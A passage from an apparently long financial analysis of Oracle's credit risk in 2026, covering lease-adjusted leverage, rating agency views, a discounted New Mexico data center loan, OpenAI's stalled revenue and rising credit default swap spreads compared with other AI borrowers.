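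S&P more likely adds each lease when it begins, at its discounted value. Discounted at 5.7 percent over 17 years, the $260 billion in leases is worth about $164 billion. If a third of the leases begin in fiscal 2027, they add $55 billion to debt. The $42 billion cash deficit and $6 billion of dividends, less $20 billion from new shares, add another $28 billion. Debt would then be about $219 billion, and leverage of 4.4 times earnings would require earnings of $50 billion, or 55 percent of forecast revenue. The adjusted figure for fiscal 2026 was 57 percent, so this reading fits S&P's forecast well.

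Dubitsky puts Oracle's real leverage at 9.3 and says its rating should be about six steps lower, close to default risk. Borrowings and lease liabilities already on the balance sheet can't produce that ratio. Even without subtracting cash or adjusting earnings, they came to only 5.6 times EBITDA in May. The rest has to come from commitments that had not yet begun, as a comparison using the adjusted earnings of $38.3 billion shows:

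| Leases not yet begun that count as debt | Total debt, billions of dollars | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 136 | 3.6 |
| A third, at discounted value | 191 | 5.0 |
| All, at discounted value | 300 | 7.8 |
| All, without discounting | 396 | 10.3 |

Dubitsky was writing in November, after the commitments had grown, so his inputs won't match these. But any calculation of this kind that uses past earnings is flawed, because it counts the rent on buildings that may open as late as 2029 and leaves out everything those buildings will earn. Almost any business that leases space before earning revenue from it would fail the same test.

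S&P's method has the opposite flaw. It leaves most of these leases out of the ratio until the buildings open, even though Oracle is already committed to them and can't cancel if demand falls.

A fairer comparison uses leases and earnings from the same year. Suppose that by fiscal 2029 all of the $260 billion in leases have begun, revenue has reached Fitch's $180 billion, and Oracle's adjusted earnings are still 57 percent of revenue. Suppose also that Oracle runs cash deficits of $42 billion in fiscal 2027 and $20 billion in fiscal 2028, and that over those two years it pays $12 billion in dividends and sells $30 billion of shares. Its debt would then be about $344 billion. S&P has said OpenAI could provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028, so the calculation attributes a third of the $180 billion, or $60 billion, to OpenAI.

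| What happens | Yearly earnings, billions of dollars | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer pays | 102 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI leaves and new customers pay half as much | 72 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI leaves and nobody takes its place | 42 | 8.1 |

If every customer pays, Oracle could be eligible for an upgrade, for which S&P would want leverage around 3.5. If Oracle lost OpenAI and found no replacement, leverage would be not far from Dubitsky's 9.3. This case is harsh, because it ignores what Oracle would save on power and staff, and Oracle would stop buying chips if it saw the loss coming. Still, 9.3 describes Oracle fairly well, but only if OpenAI fails. Whether OpenAI pays matters much more than the lease accounting.

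Chang called the mismatch between Oracle's long leases and its shorter customer contracts an "absolutely key risk", and said one has to assume that AI demand several years from now will be at least as strong as it is today.

### Forecasts that S&P itself doubts

Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, criticizes the rating from another side. Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, draws largely on what S&P said in a call about the downgrade on 13 July. On the call, S&P described Oracle and SpaceX as "no doubt outliers for investment-grade" and said that Oracle's AI business had no moat, meaning no lasting advantage over competitors. Koharki says S&P also conceded that Oracle's financial ratios are not currently investment grade. S&P kept the rating at investment grade because it expected Oracle to be "harvesting cash flow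 at years three, four, five of their contracts".

Oracle's debt could grow faster than its interest costs even if lenders charged it more, which weakens one of Koharki's objections. S&P expects the debt to grow by 412 percent between 2022 and 2028 and interest costs by 271 percent. Koharki says this is possible only if Oracle's interest rates fall substantially, which shouldn't happen to a company in worsening condition. His figures do imply that interest per dollar of debt falls by about 28 percent. But S&P's debt figure includes leases, whose cost usually appears in the accounts as rent. A building that opens late in the year also adds its whole lease to debt but only a few months of cost.

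He is on firmer ground about the forecasts. S&P raised its estimate of fiscal 2027 capital expenditure by almost 60 percent after talking to Oracle, complained of "playing catch up", and called Oracle a "show me" story with limited visibility. An agency that missed the next year's spending by so much can't be very sure about fiscal 2029, yet its rating depends on cash flow turning positive by then. (Koharki gives the deadline as 2028, perhaps because he labels the fiscal years differently.)

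S&P's argument about timing is sound for a single contract. In Magouyrk's $60 billion example, Oracle recovers its cash in the fourth year of service. But the company as a whole will recover its cash only if it stops adding new contracts faster than old ones pay off. S&P and Fitch both assume that spending will slow, while Oracle's backlog and lease commitments were still growing in August.

### What a promise to stay investment grade is worth

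S&P also relies on Oracle's stated commitment to an investment-grade rating. Dubitsky finds this absurd, since any borrower can make such a promise. That is too dismissive, because Oracle has backed its promise by selling stock, and a company that didn't care about its lenders would probably have sold only bonds. Oracle raised $5 billion from preferred stock in February and $20 billion from ordinary shares by the end of August. On 2 November it priced another $10 billion of shares at $116 each, 11.2 percent below the last closing price, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). At the closing price, it would have needed to sell almost 10 million fewer shares to raise the same amount.

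S&P Global Ratings also cut Oracle's rating in June 2022, from BBB+ to BBB, after Oracle bought the hospital records company Cerner. The agency wrote that an investment-grade rating would probably require fewer share buybacks and less debt, and Oracle kept its BBB for four more years. However, Oracle can't end fifteen-year leases as easily as it can stop buybacks.

Oracle has kept its other financial promises less well. The November sale also included $10 billion of bonds, although Oracle had said twice that it didn't expect to sell more bonds in 2026. The sale used up the whole $20 billion limit that Oracle had set in late October for new fundraising through 2030. *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that Oracle reached the limit only five days after setting it.

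Keeping to that limit would prevent Oracle from selling more shares after 2026, which S&P was counting on it to do if its finances weakened. In the fiscal 2027 calculation above, each $5 billion of new shares would lower leverage by about 0.1, so a modest sale could keep Oracle under 4.5, but it would break Oracle's promise to shareholders.

The limit also leaves Oracle with little cash to absorb a setback. In November, Fitch counted more than $37 billion of cash and securities, not including the $20 billion from the sale. If S&P's forecast for the fiscal 2027 deficit is right, about $37 billion of it was still to come after August. After dividends and debt repayments, Oracle would enter fiscal 2028 with roughly $10 billion. Oracle told Moody's that it had enough to last until the AI business pays for its own growth in fiscal 2029. For that to be true, fiscal 2028 has to be much better than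 fiscal 2027, or customers and chip suppliers have to cover more of the cost than S&P assumed in July.

### What a fall to junk would do

Lindsay Tyler, the Morgan Stanley credit analyst who had warned about Oracle's swaps in 2025, said at the end of July that Oracle's risk of becoming a "fallen angel" (a company that drops from investment grade to junk) was medium-term, not immediate. She thought a second agency might lower its rating to the equivalent of BBB- by the end of the year. As of 2 November, neither Moody's nor Fitch had done so.

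Many investment funds follow Bloomberg's index of investment-grade US corporate bonds, which uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Another one-step downgrade by S&P would therefore not remove Oracle from the index unless Moody's or Fitch also lowered the company's rating by two steps.

Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the index in July, more than any other company outside finance except Amazon, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. If they were removed, funds that copy the index would have to sell, and so would some investors whose rules forbid junk. Others, including many insurers, could keep the bonds but would have to hold more capital against them. The buyers would mostly be funds that specialize in junk debt, a much smaller market, and they would want a lower price. If yields rose by one percentage point and the bonds behaved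 like ten-year bonds, holders would lose about $8 billion. Some would sell before the downgrade to avoid this, which could cause the loss months earlier.

Falling bond prices would not raise the interest on Oracle's existing fixed-rate bonds, but they would make new bonds more expensive. Oracle is already paying much of that extra cost. The bonds it sold in November pay between 7 and 8.65 percent, and Ranganathan describes yields of 7 to 8 percent as normal for debt below investment grade. In February Oracle had paid 5.7 percent on its ten-year bonds. The greater danger is that Oracle would find too few buyers when it needs $10 or $20 billion at once.

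A company rated junk can often still borrow by pledging property to its lenders. David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, pointed out that Oracle can't sell or pledge data centers it only rents. It could pledge its chips, but they lose value quickly.

A lower rating would add little to the interest on Oracle's $10 billion credit line, but other financing depends on the rating too:

- **Short-term borrowing.** When S&P cut the main rating in July, it also lowered the rating on Oracle's commercial paper, which companies sell to borrow for a few months or less, from A-2 to A-3. Few money-market funds buy paper rated A-3.
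- **Developers' debt.** Ranganathan reports that the terms of the $14 billion of debt for the Michigan data center are explicitly linked to Oracle's rating.
- **Leases.** Oracle warns in its annual report that a downgrade could affect the terms of long-term commitments, including data center leases.

The warning about leases may matter most, because Oracle's expansion depends on developers who can borrow against its promise to pay rent. If Oracle were rated junk, banks would charge those developers more or lend them less, and the developers would ask Oracle for higher rent or a deposit. Leases Oracle has already signed may protect it from some of this, depending on their terms.

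Electricity suppliers also want protection, because they face the same risk as the landlord. A utility that builds power lines and plants for a data center has few other customers for them if the tenant leaves. In Wisconsin, the state regulator set new credit rules for companies whose data centers get their power from the utility We Energies. Oracle challenged those rules in court shortly before the downgrade, according to the local news service Milwaukee NNS.

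## September to December 2026: late data centers, falling loan prices and OpenAI's revenue

On 10 September 2026, Oracle told analysts that construction of its data center campus in New Mexico was "definitely on track", according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). Eight days later, banks were quoting the campus's $18 billion construction loan at about 90 cents on the dollar, a sign of trouble, according to the Chinese financial news report *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* (高). On 24 September, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a legal notice to protect itself if the site opened late.

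S&P had cut Oracle's rating in July mainly because the company was spending so much. Lenders now also had to consider whether Oracle would get its data centers on time. In early December they learned that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing.

### The campus in New Mexico

The campus, Project Jupiter, covers 1,400 acres in Doña Ana County and is one of the sites for the 4.5 gigawatts that Oracle has promised OpenAI. Stack Infrastructure, a developer owned by Blue Owl, is building it for Oracle to rent. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) gives a planned capacity of 2.45 gigawatts and a target date of 2028. If both capacity figures measure power the same way, the campus accounts for more than half of the 4.5 gigawatts.

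The main obstacle is electricity. Oracle plans to run the campus on fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it, so the site needs a gas pipeline. By mid-August the pipeline had been refused twice and its backers were looking for another route, according to the news site that published 高's report. Opponents had also legally challenged the project's water and air-quality permits, according to *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*, a Reuters story reprinted by KSL.

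Oracle's notice invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses or delays a party's obligations when events outside its control prevent them from being met. Bloomberg's sources said Oracle wanted to be able to delay payments if the campus failed to open in 2028, and wasn't trying to leave the project. It was unclear whether the notice would free Oracle from those payments.

Oracle told Reuters that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule." Blue Owl said the notice "does not change the financial commitments to this multi-year project", which all but confirms that Oracle sent one. Both statements are compatible with Bloomberg's report, because a tenant can send such a notice to preserve its rights before anything is late. Neither company gave a later opening date. The New Mexico project is therefore at risk of a delay of unknown length, while Abilene's completion date has already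 slipped by about six months.

The notice is a little puzzling. Oracle has said it pays no rent until a data center is finished and has power, so it would have no rent to delay. The New Mexico lease may be different. Oracle told Reuters that it was "reimagining" the project's power plan, which suggests that Oracle, not Stack, is responsible for the electricity there. Stack could then finish the buildings, ask for rent and blame Oracle for the missing power. If this guess is right, Oracle's usual terms have at least one large exception.

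In Magouyrk's example contract, each gigawatt requires about $25 billion of equipment and brings in about $10 billion of revenue a year. At those rates, a one-year delay to the whole 2.45-gigawatt New Mexico campus would postpone about $25 billion of revenue and $61 billion of equipment purchases. If the 2.45 gigawatts include power for cooling, as Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts do, the delay would postpone closer to $17 billion of revenue and $42 billion of purchases.

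A delay would therefore improve Oracle's free cash flow at first, if Oracle learned of it before buying the chips, but would hurt the company later. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said investors were worried that Oracle would have to wait longer to turn some of its backlog into revenue. He added that delays hurt Oracle more than its larger rivals because Oracle was in "the most tenuous of cash positions". Oracle's shares fell more than 3 percent that day.

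### How much capacity is running

By 10 September, Oracle had six of Abilene's eight buildings in service. Including cooling, they draw about 0.9 gigawatts, or 16 percent of the 5.7 gigawatts Oracle plans to supply to OpenAI. If the last two buildings have since opened, the share is 21 percent. It may be slightly higher if Oracle has started up any capacity at its other campuses.

Oracle delivered 850 megawatts across all its sites in the quarter to August, according to the site that published 高's report, about twice as much as in the quarter to February. At least in the summer, it kept up with the pace its three-year plan requires.

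Even so, delivering 4.5 gigawatts at that pace would take more than five quarters. Oracle would finish around the end of 2027 if every new megawatt went to OpenAI, but it has also promised capacity to Meta and others. Oracle can't charge for computing it hasn't delivered, so OpenAI probably won't owe it the full $60 billion a year until at least 2028.

### A loan at 90 cents on the dollar

The roughly 20 banks that made the $18 billion loan in November 2025 planned to sell the debt on, Bloomberg Law reported at the time. By September 2026 the sale had stalled. 高 reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that the banks were left with more Oracle-related debt than they had planned to keep.

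On 18 September, banks in the lending group, including Santander and Jefferies, were privately quoting the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Healthy loans usually trade close to their full value, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, a Chinese news brief. At those prices, the whole loan was worth $16.0 to $16.4 billion.

Dubitsky wrote in November that the loan had "traded" near 90 cents on the dollar. That figure probably comes from the September quotes. A quote is weaker evidence than a sale because it is the price at which a bank is willing to discuss a deal, and the amount on offer may be small.

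A price of 90 cents means that a new buyer wants a higher return than the original banks accepted, not that lenders expect to lose 10 percent of their money. The Vantage loans pay about 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate and last four years, or six with extensions. If the New Mexico loan has the same terms, a buyer who pays 90 cents in September 2026 receives that interest on the full dollar and collects an extra 10 cents when the developer repays the loan. That buyer would earn about 6.6 points above the benchmark if repayment comes after three years, or about 5.1 if it comes after five.

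Insuring Oracle's debt cost only about 2.2 points a year at the end of August, so Oracle's credit risk explains less than half of the compensation a buyer of the loan would have wanted. The rest has to cover the project's risks, such as the missing pipeline, and the difficulty of reselling the loan. This is at least as consistent with local opposition, which 钛媒体 blamed in its headline, as with Oracle's finances being the problem.

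If the price falls further, not everyone involved loses money:

- **Blue Owl** put several billion dollars of equity into the project, and it would be the first to lose if the campus turned out to be worth less than it cost. A lower loan price alone doesn't take anything from it, but suggests that its stake has become riskier.
- **Banks that sell** take the loss immediately. At 90 cents, the discount on the whole loan is $1.8 billion, or an average of $90 million for each of 20 banks.
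- **Banks that keep the loan** still get all their money back if the developer repays it, but they have less room to lend to the next project.
- **Oracle** owes the same rent whatever the loan trades at.

Banks of this size can easily absorb $90 million each. The price matters more for campuses that developers haven't financed yet. A bank has little reason to make a new Oracle-linked loan at 2.5 points above the benchmark when it can buy an existing one that yields 5 or 6 points above. If lenders demanded the same return on another $18 billion loan, the developer would pay about $470 million to $740 million more in annual interest and would try to recover it through Oracle's rent.

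Developers can also borrow outside banks, as with the bond-market financing for the Michigan site. JPMorgan expects investment-grade lending to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years, and junk bonds and similar loans to provide about $350 billion. A project that lenders regard as junk would compete for a pool of money about one-sixth as large.

### The ING auction

A $25 million slice of the New Mexico loan went up for auction on 5 November. Bloomberg reported that it was part of a package of about a dozen data center loans worth $500 million, with bids due on 19 November. Bloomberg later identified the seller as the Dutch bank ING, which didn't confirm the report. Ehsan called the slice the first Stargate debt to be tested on price in an open sale.

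The slice is only 0.14 percent of the loan. At 90 cents on the dollar, its seller would lose $2.5 million. A bank may sell good loans because it has lent too much to one industry. Nobody had said that any of these borrowers were in trouble, but selling a dozen loans at once is unusual because banks normally sell them quietly, one at a time.

Oracle's shares fell 6.9 percent to $115.16 that day. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 5.5 percent, so most of Oracle's drop was part of a wider sell-off.

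### OpenAI misses its target

In early December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20 percent below its internal target for the fourth quarter. OpenAI wouldn't say how it calculates the figure, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The target must have been about $62 billion a year. At a little over $4 billion a month, OpenAI's revenue was about $1 billion a month short of that.

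The *Journal's* sources mostly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Consumers and businesses had spent less than OpenAI hoped, and Anthropic was competing hard for customers who use AI for programming and office work, according to the Taiwanese news report *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (自由時報, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it was "still in the very early stages of realizing the economic potential of this technology". It said that its advertising business was growing quickly, that it had found new customers in cybersecurity, and that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. None of this contradicts the *Journal's* figures, and the doubling came before total revenue stalled.

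However, two flat months are not much evidence of a lasting problem. OpenAI's revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). If that figure compares annualized revenue at the end of each quarter, revenue still grew by an average of more than 8 percent a month between the end of June and the end of November.

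OpenAI may not be behind its earlier plan. In an internal presentation in July, it reportedly forecast revenue of $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030. At the present rate, it would bring in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, more than a third of the 2026 forecast. OpenAI may have raised its fourth-quarter target after a very good summer and then missed the higher figure.

The years after 2026 are much harder. To get from $36 billion to $350 billion in four years, OpenAI has to grow by about 77 percent a year. The table assumes that it grows at that rate every year and compares its revenue with the $60 billion a year it owes Oracle on average:

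| Year | OpenAI's revenue on plan | $60 billion as a share of it | Revenue 20 percent below plan | $60 billion as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $64 billion | 94% | $51 billion | 118% |
| 2028 | $112 billion | 53% | $90 billion | 67% |
| 2029 | $198 billion | 30% | $159 billion | 38% |
| 2030 | $350 billion | 17% | $280 billion | 21% |

The first row exaggerates the burden, because OpenAI's payments will start well below $60 billion. If OpenAI's revenue stays at the November rate throughout 2027, it will be about 20 percent below plan for that year.

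OpenAI paid Oracle less than $6.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and its payments will have to rise steeply. Oracle plans to earn $77 billion in infrastructure revenue in fiscal 2028, which implies total revenue of nearly $130 billion if infrastructure's share matches S&P's forecast. If OpenAI provides more than a third of that total, as S&P expects, it will pay Oracle at least $43 billion, which is over six times as much as in fiscal 2026 and most of what OpenAI was earning from all its customers in November 2026.

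### How long OpenAI's money lasts

OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so it has to pay for computing partly with investors' money. Its operating loss was $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to Landymore. If that was the third quarter, its revenue was probably no more than about $12.5 billion, so it spent at least two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, *The Information* reported. Someone familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available cash, which the source didn't say, the money would last almost three years at the 2026 rate.

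But OpenAI plans to spend faster. In July it forecast that it would use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. If that total still holds, $233 billion of it falls after 2026, an average of $58 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI's $130 billion would run out in early 2029, and it would need another $103 billion to last through 2030. The forecast presumably includes its payments to Oracle, so under this plan OpenAI can keep its promises only if investors supply the $103 billion.

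If OpenAI's revenue were 20 percent below the July plan from 2027 to 2030 and it didn't reduce its spending, it would have to raise another $145 billion, more than doubling the total to about $248 billion. In practice it would spend less, but the obvious place to cut is computing, a large part of which Oracle supplies.

By November, investors had become harder to persuade. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount and valuation it sought. The money would cover about four months of OpenAI's planned cash use, so the round matters more as a sign of investor demand than as a source of funding.

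OpenAI hopes to raise much more by selling shares to the public in 2027. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), quoting *The Guardian*, reports that OpenAI had decided against doing so in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest public offering ever, so the market can provide sums of that size. OpenAI would need to raise that much and find about another $20 billion, after a quarter in which it lost customers to Anthropic.

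Anthropic's success is bad for OpenAI but less clearly bad for Oracle. Businesses that switch from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's still need computing power, and Anthropic has been willing to rent it from SpaceX. High renewal prices for Oracle's older chips and Microsoft's quick decision to rent the Abilene expansion site suggest that capacity is scarce. If OpenAI needed less than it had ordered, Oracle could probably find other tenants for some of its buildings. Finding tenants for several gigawatts at once would be harder, especially if OpenAI's trouble made investors less willing to fund other AI companies.

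### Oracle says the contract is funded

On 20 November, Oracle said that it had secured all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract. It expected free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, between December 2027 and May 2028, and to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029, 自由時報 reports. Oracle had been less precise before. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026), written a week later, still quotes Oracle's finance chief, Maxson, as declining to say when free cash flow would turn positive.

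The statement addresses one of the lenders' main worries, that Oracle would have to keep selling bonds to finish the data centers. It is plausible, given the $20 billion Oracle had raised that month and the prepayments it expected from customers. But it covers only Oracle's ability to build the data centers, not OpenAI's ability to pay for them, and Oracle's cash flow targets depend on those payments.

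If OpenAI owed Oracle $60 billion in fiscal 2029 and paid 20 percent less, Oracle would lose $12 billion, equal to 40 percent of its $30 billion target. It would save little by running fewer machines, because it would already have bought the chips and would still owe the rent. If OpenAI paid nothing and no other customer replaced it, Oracle's free cash flow would be strongly negative again.

By 5 December there were no reports that OpenAI had cancelled any orders. A delay in New Mexico could help OpenAI by giving its revenue more time to grow before bills come due. For the same reason, Oracle and OpenAI might agree to spread the contract over a longer period. Oracle would keep its largest customer but wait longer for revenue, while rent on finished buildings would still be due on the original dates.

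### Prices on 4 December

The price of insuring Oracle's debt had been rising quickly for weeks before the news about OpenAI. On 4 December it rose 21.27 basis points to a record 384.87, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026), citing the data company Markit. BriefTea's summary of a Reuters report gives the same number. 自由時報 gives 388, perhaps from later in the day or another provider.

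| Date in 2026 | Spread in basis points | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | About 218 | $218,000 | 17% |
| 12 November | About 300 | $300,000 | 23% |
| 24 November | 356 | $356,000 | 26% |
| 25 November | 377 | $377,000 | 28% |
| 3 December | 364 | $364,000 | 27% |
| 4 December | 385 | $385,000 | 28% |

The August figure is calculated from Duprey's statement that the spread rose 73 percent in three months to 377, and the 3 December figure by subtracting that Friday's rise. Dubitsky gives the figure for 12 November. 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), published on the morning of 25 November in China, gives the figure for 24 November. The jump between 24 and 25 November may partly reflect different data providers.

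The last column uses the same formula as for March and assumes 40 percent recovery. Compounding the default rate continuously instead of once a year gives 27 percent for 4 December. These are again upper estimates. If half the price is the sellers' extra charge for risk, the implied chance of default is about 15 percent.

The spread's rise to 300 was closer to threefold than fivefold, based on ICE's November 2025 figures of 111 and above. Dubitsky says the spread had been under 60 a year earlier, which would make the rise fivefold. By December, the spread was almost twice its March peak.

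At this price, banks can no longer insure construction loans without losing money on them. On $1 billion lent at the Vantage loans' margin, a bank earns $25 million a year above the benchmark rate, but full protection against an Oracle default would cost $38.5 million. A new lender would have to charge more, lend without protection, or not lend at all.

Oracle's bonds fell too. Those due in 2031 yielded 8.47 percent, according to Reuters. 信報's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*, a Hong Kong news report, puts the yield on bonds due in 2036 at a record 8.91 percent. If these are the ten-year bonds that Oracle sold in February at 5.7 percent, their price had fallen to about 80 cents on the dollar in ten months.

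In December 2025, Jordan Chalfin and Michael Pugh of CreditSights saw an attractive long-term opportunity in Oracle's bonds, although they called its disclosure of $248 billion in lease commitments a "bombshell", according to Wealth Professional's *Oracle’s race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line*. Investors who agreed with them may still be right if they hold the bonds until Oracle repays them, but those who had to sell in December 2026 probably took a loss.

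On 4 December, Oracle's shares fell below $100, about half their price at the start of the year. Investors who had bought $10 billion of new shares at $116 a month earlier were down about 14 percent. Reports of the day's fall range from 7.8 percent (Reuters) to more than 9 percent, probably because the journalists were writing at different times of day.

There was other bad news for technology shares besides OpenAI's revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, and Nvidia fell by about 8 percent. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12 percent, while Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, Forlini reports. This suggests that investors were more worried about the companies that supply OpenAI than about demand for AI in general, though one day's prices aren't enough to be sure.

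信報 saw little risk to Oracle's sales over the next twelve months but more doubt about its target of $225 billion for fiscal 2030. That distinction is reasonable because OpenAI has enough money to pay its bills for now, and Oracle can't send it the largest bills until more data centers are finished. But an average year of the OpenAI contract would provide more than a quarter of the 2030 target.

Investors may eventually learn more about the contract from a court case. In early December, a judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss a lawsuit by bondholders who accuse Oracle of hiding its dependence on OpenAI (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*). The judge hasn't decided whether Oracle misled anyone, but the case can now move toward discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Oracle may then have to reveal a figure it has never disclosed.

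## How Oracle compares with other companies borrowing for AI

Other companies' AI debt, like Oracle's, became expensive to insure in 2026. On 25 November, insuring $10 million of debt for a year cost $296,000 if the borrower was SpaceX and $1.3 million if it was CoreWeave, according to Duprey. SpaceX develops AI but also builds rockets and runs a satellite internet service, while CoreWeave's business is almost entirely renting out AI chips.

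The table compares these two and Oracle with the four largest builders of AI data centers. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) gives the ratings for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and the Chinese financial news report *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了”* (董) gives SpaceX's. The October records in the last column come from Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026).

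| Company | Credit rating | Cash, debt and spending | Main users of its computing power | Swap spread in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | Low debt; free cash flow shrinking | Itself and cloud customers | Not among the reported records |
| Alphabet | AA+ | More cash than debt; free cash flow shrinking | Itself and cloud customers | About 45 in March, a record in October |
| Amazon | AA | Free cash flow barely positive in July | Itself and cloud customers | Record in October, far below Oracle's |
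| Meta | Above Oracle's at Moody's in March | Sold $30 billion of bonds in one day in October 2025 | Mainly itself | Record in October, far below Oracle's |
| SpaceX | BBB | $93.5 billion of cash, $65.5 billion of liabilities of all kinds; spent $18.4 billion on capital expenditure in one quarter | Itself, Anthropic and Alphabet | 296 |
| Oracle | BBB- | $36.4 billion of cash, $125.3 billion of borrowings; spent $28.5 billion in one quarter, with free cash flow of −$5.4 billion | Customers; OpenAI accounts for about half of the backlog | 377 |
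| CoreWeave | Bonds priced as distressed in October | Nearly $50 billion of debt; makes a loss | Customers, including AI labs | 1,314 |

SpaceX's price implies a 22 percent chance of default within five years, by the formula used earlier for Oracle. Duprey gives 68 percent for CoreWeave. As with Oracle, these are upper estimates.

### Cash, customers and buildings

The largest companies have older businesses that bring in enormous amounts of cash. In December 2025, Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, said that a rise in debt like that of the late 1990s was "certainly not the bulk of what's happening today", and Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* reported that the data center giants other than Oracle were still paying mainly with cash.

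By July 2026 this had become less true. Quirke wrote that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle could no longer pay for everything from the cash they generate. That slightly overstates the case, because he also wrote that Amazon's free cash flow was still just above zero, so its operations had covered its capital expenditure. Such a company borrows to keep a reserve or to pay for other things. Oracle's operations, excluding customers' prepayments, covered only about half of its capital expenditure in fiscal 2026.

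The difference matters most if demand for AI falls. As Quirke points out, a company that builds with its own cash can spend less and wait, while one that has borrowed still owes the money.

CoreWeave's loan documents show roughly how much dependence on one customer can limit a company's borrowing. Its lenders will advance at most 90 cents on the dollar against a contract with an investment-grade customer and 75 cents against any other, a group that includes the leading AI labs, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Cape Fear's arithmetic implies that these limits apply to the cost of the chips. If so, CoreWeave needs $1 billion of its own money to buy $10 billion of chips for a customer like Microsoft, but $2.5 billion for an AI lab. Oracle's bondholders lack this protection because they lend to the whole company, whoever its customers are.

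Other large companies also lease their buildings. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that five of them had off-balance-sheet lease commitments equal to 113 percent of their adjusted debt. In May, Oracle had $260 billion of such commitments, about 155 percent of its borrowings and recorded lease liabilities combined. Rating agencies also adjust debt in other ways, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but Oracle seems to rely on leases more than the group as a whole.

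Some companies sign shorter leases and guarantee what the building will be worth when they leave. Meta has made such a guarantee for up to $28 billion, and it doesn't appear as a liability on its balance sheet. If a company guaranteed a value of $28 billion and the campus was worth only $20 billion when it left, it would owe the landlord $8 billion. Such a company can leave sooner than Oracle can under a fifteen-year lease, but it may have to pay a large sum when data centers are losing value.

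Meta also differs from Oracle in using most of its computing power itself, so it has no customers who could stop paying for its AI data centers, but also no customer contracts to help fund them. Lenders charged Oracle more than Meta even before the trouble started, despite Oracle's signed contracts. Oracle's 40-year bonds sold at 137 basis points above US government bonds in September 2025, and Meta's sold at 110 five weeks later, according to figures from the business school IESE. Meta's advertising already brings in cash, while most of Oracle's contracted revenue depends on data centers that it hasn't finished.

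Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are somewhere in between. S&P says larger cloud companies can use spare capacity themselves, but a company that had just lost a large AI customer might not need several more gigawatts for its own products.

### The case that Oracle is an outlier

On this view, Oracle's trouble comes from its own balance sheet, and a richer company could sign the same contracts without alarming anyone. Quirke calculated that Oracle's ratio of debt to shareholders' equity was nearly 20 times Alphabet's. He concluded that Oracle was the only one of the four companies he compared with no room left in its credit rating.

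*银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董), which relays a story in *The Information*, reports that the extra yield investors demanded on the large cloud companies' bonds rose by about 0.25 percentage points between the start of 2026 and early autumn, compared with 0.04 for investment-grade bonds in general. The spread on Oracle's credit default swaps rose by about 1.2 percentage points between mid-December 2025 and early October 2026. Swaps and bonds differ, but not by enough to explain such a large gap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to spend about $700 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, so lenders had clearly noticed their borrowing but didn't consider it very dangerous.

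Record swap spreads at other companies are weaker evidence than they sound, because a spread can be a record for one company and still be well below Oracle's. In early October, the market put Nvidia's chance of default within five years at just over 7 percent, which corresponds to a spread of about 86 basis points, compared with 261 for Oracle. SpaceX's record covered only a few months because the company listed its shares in June.

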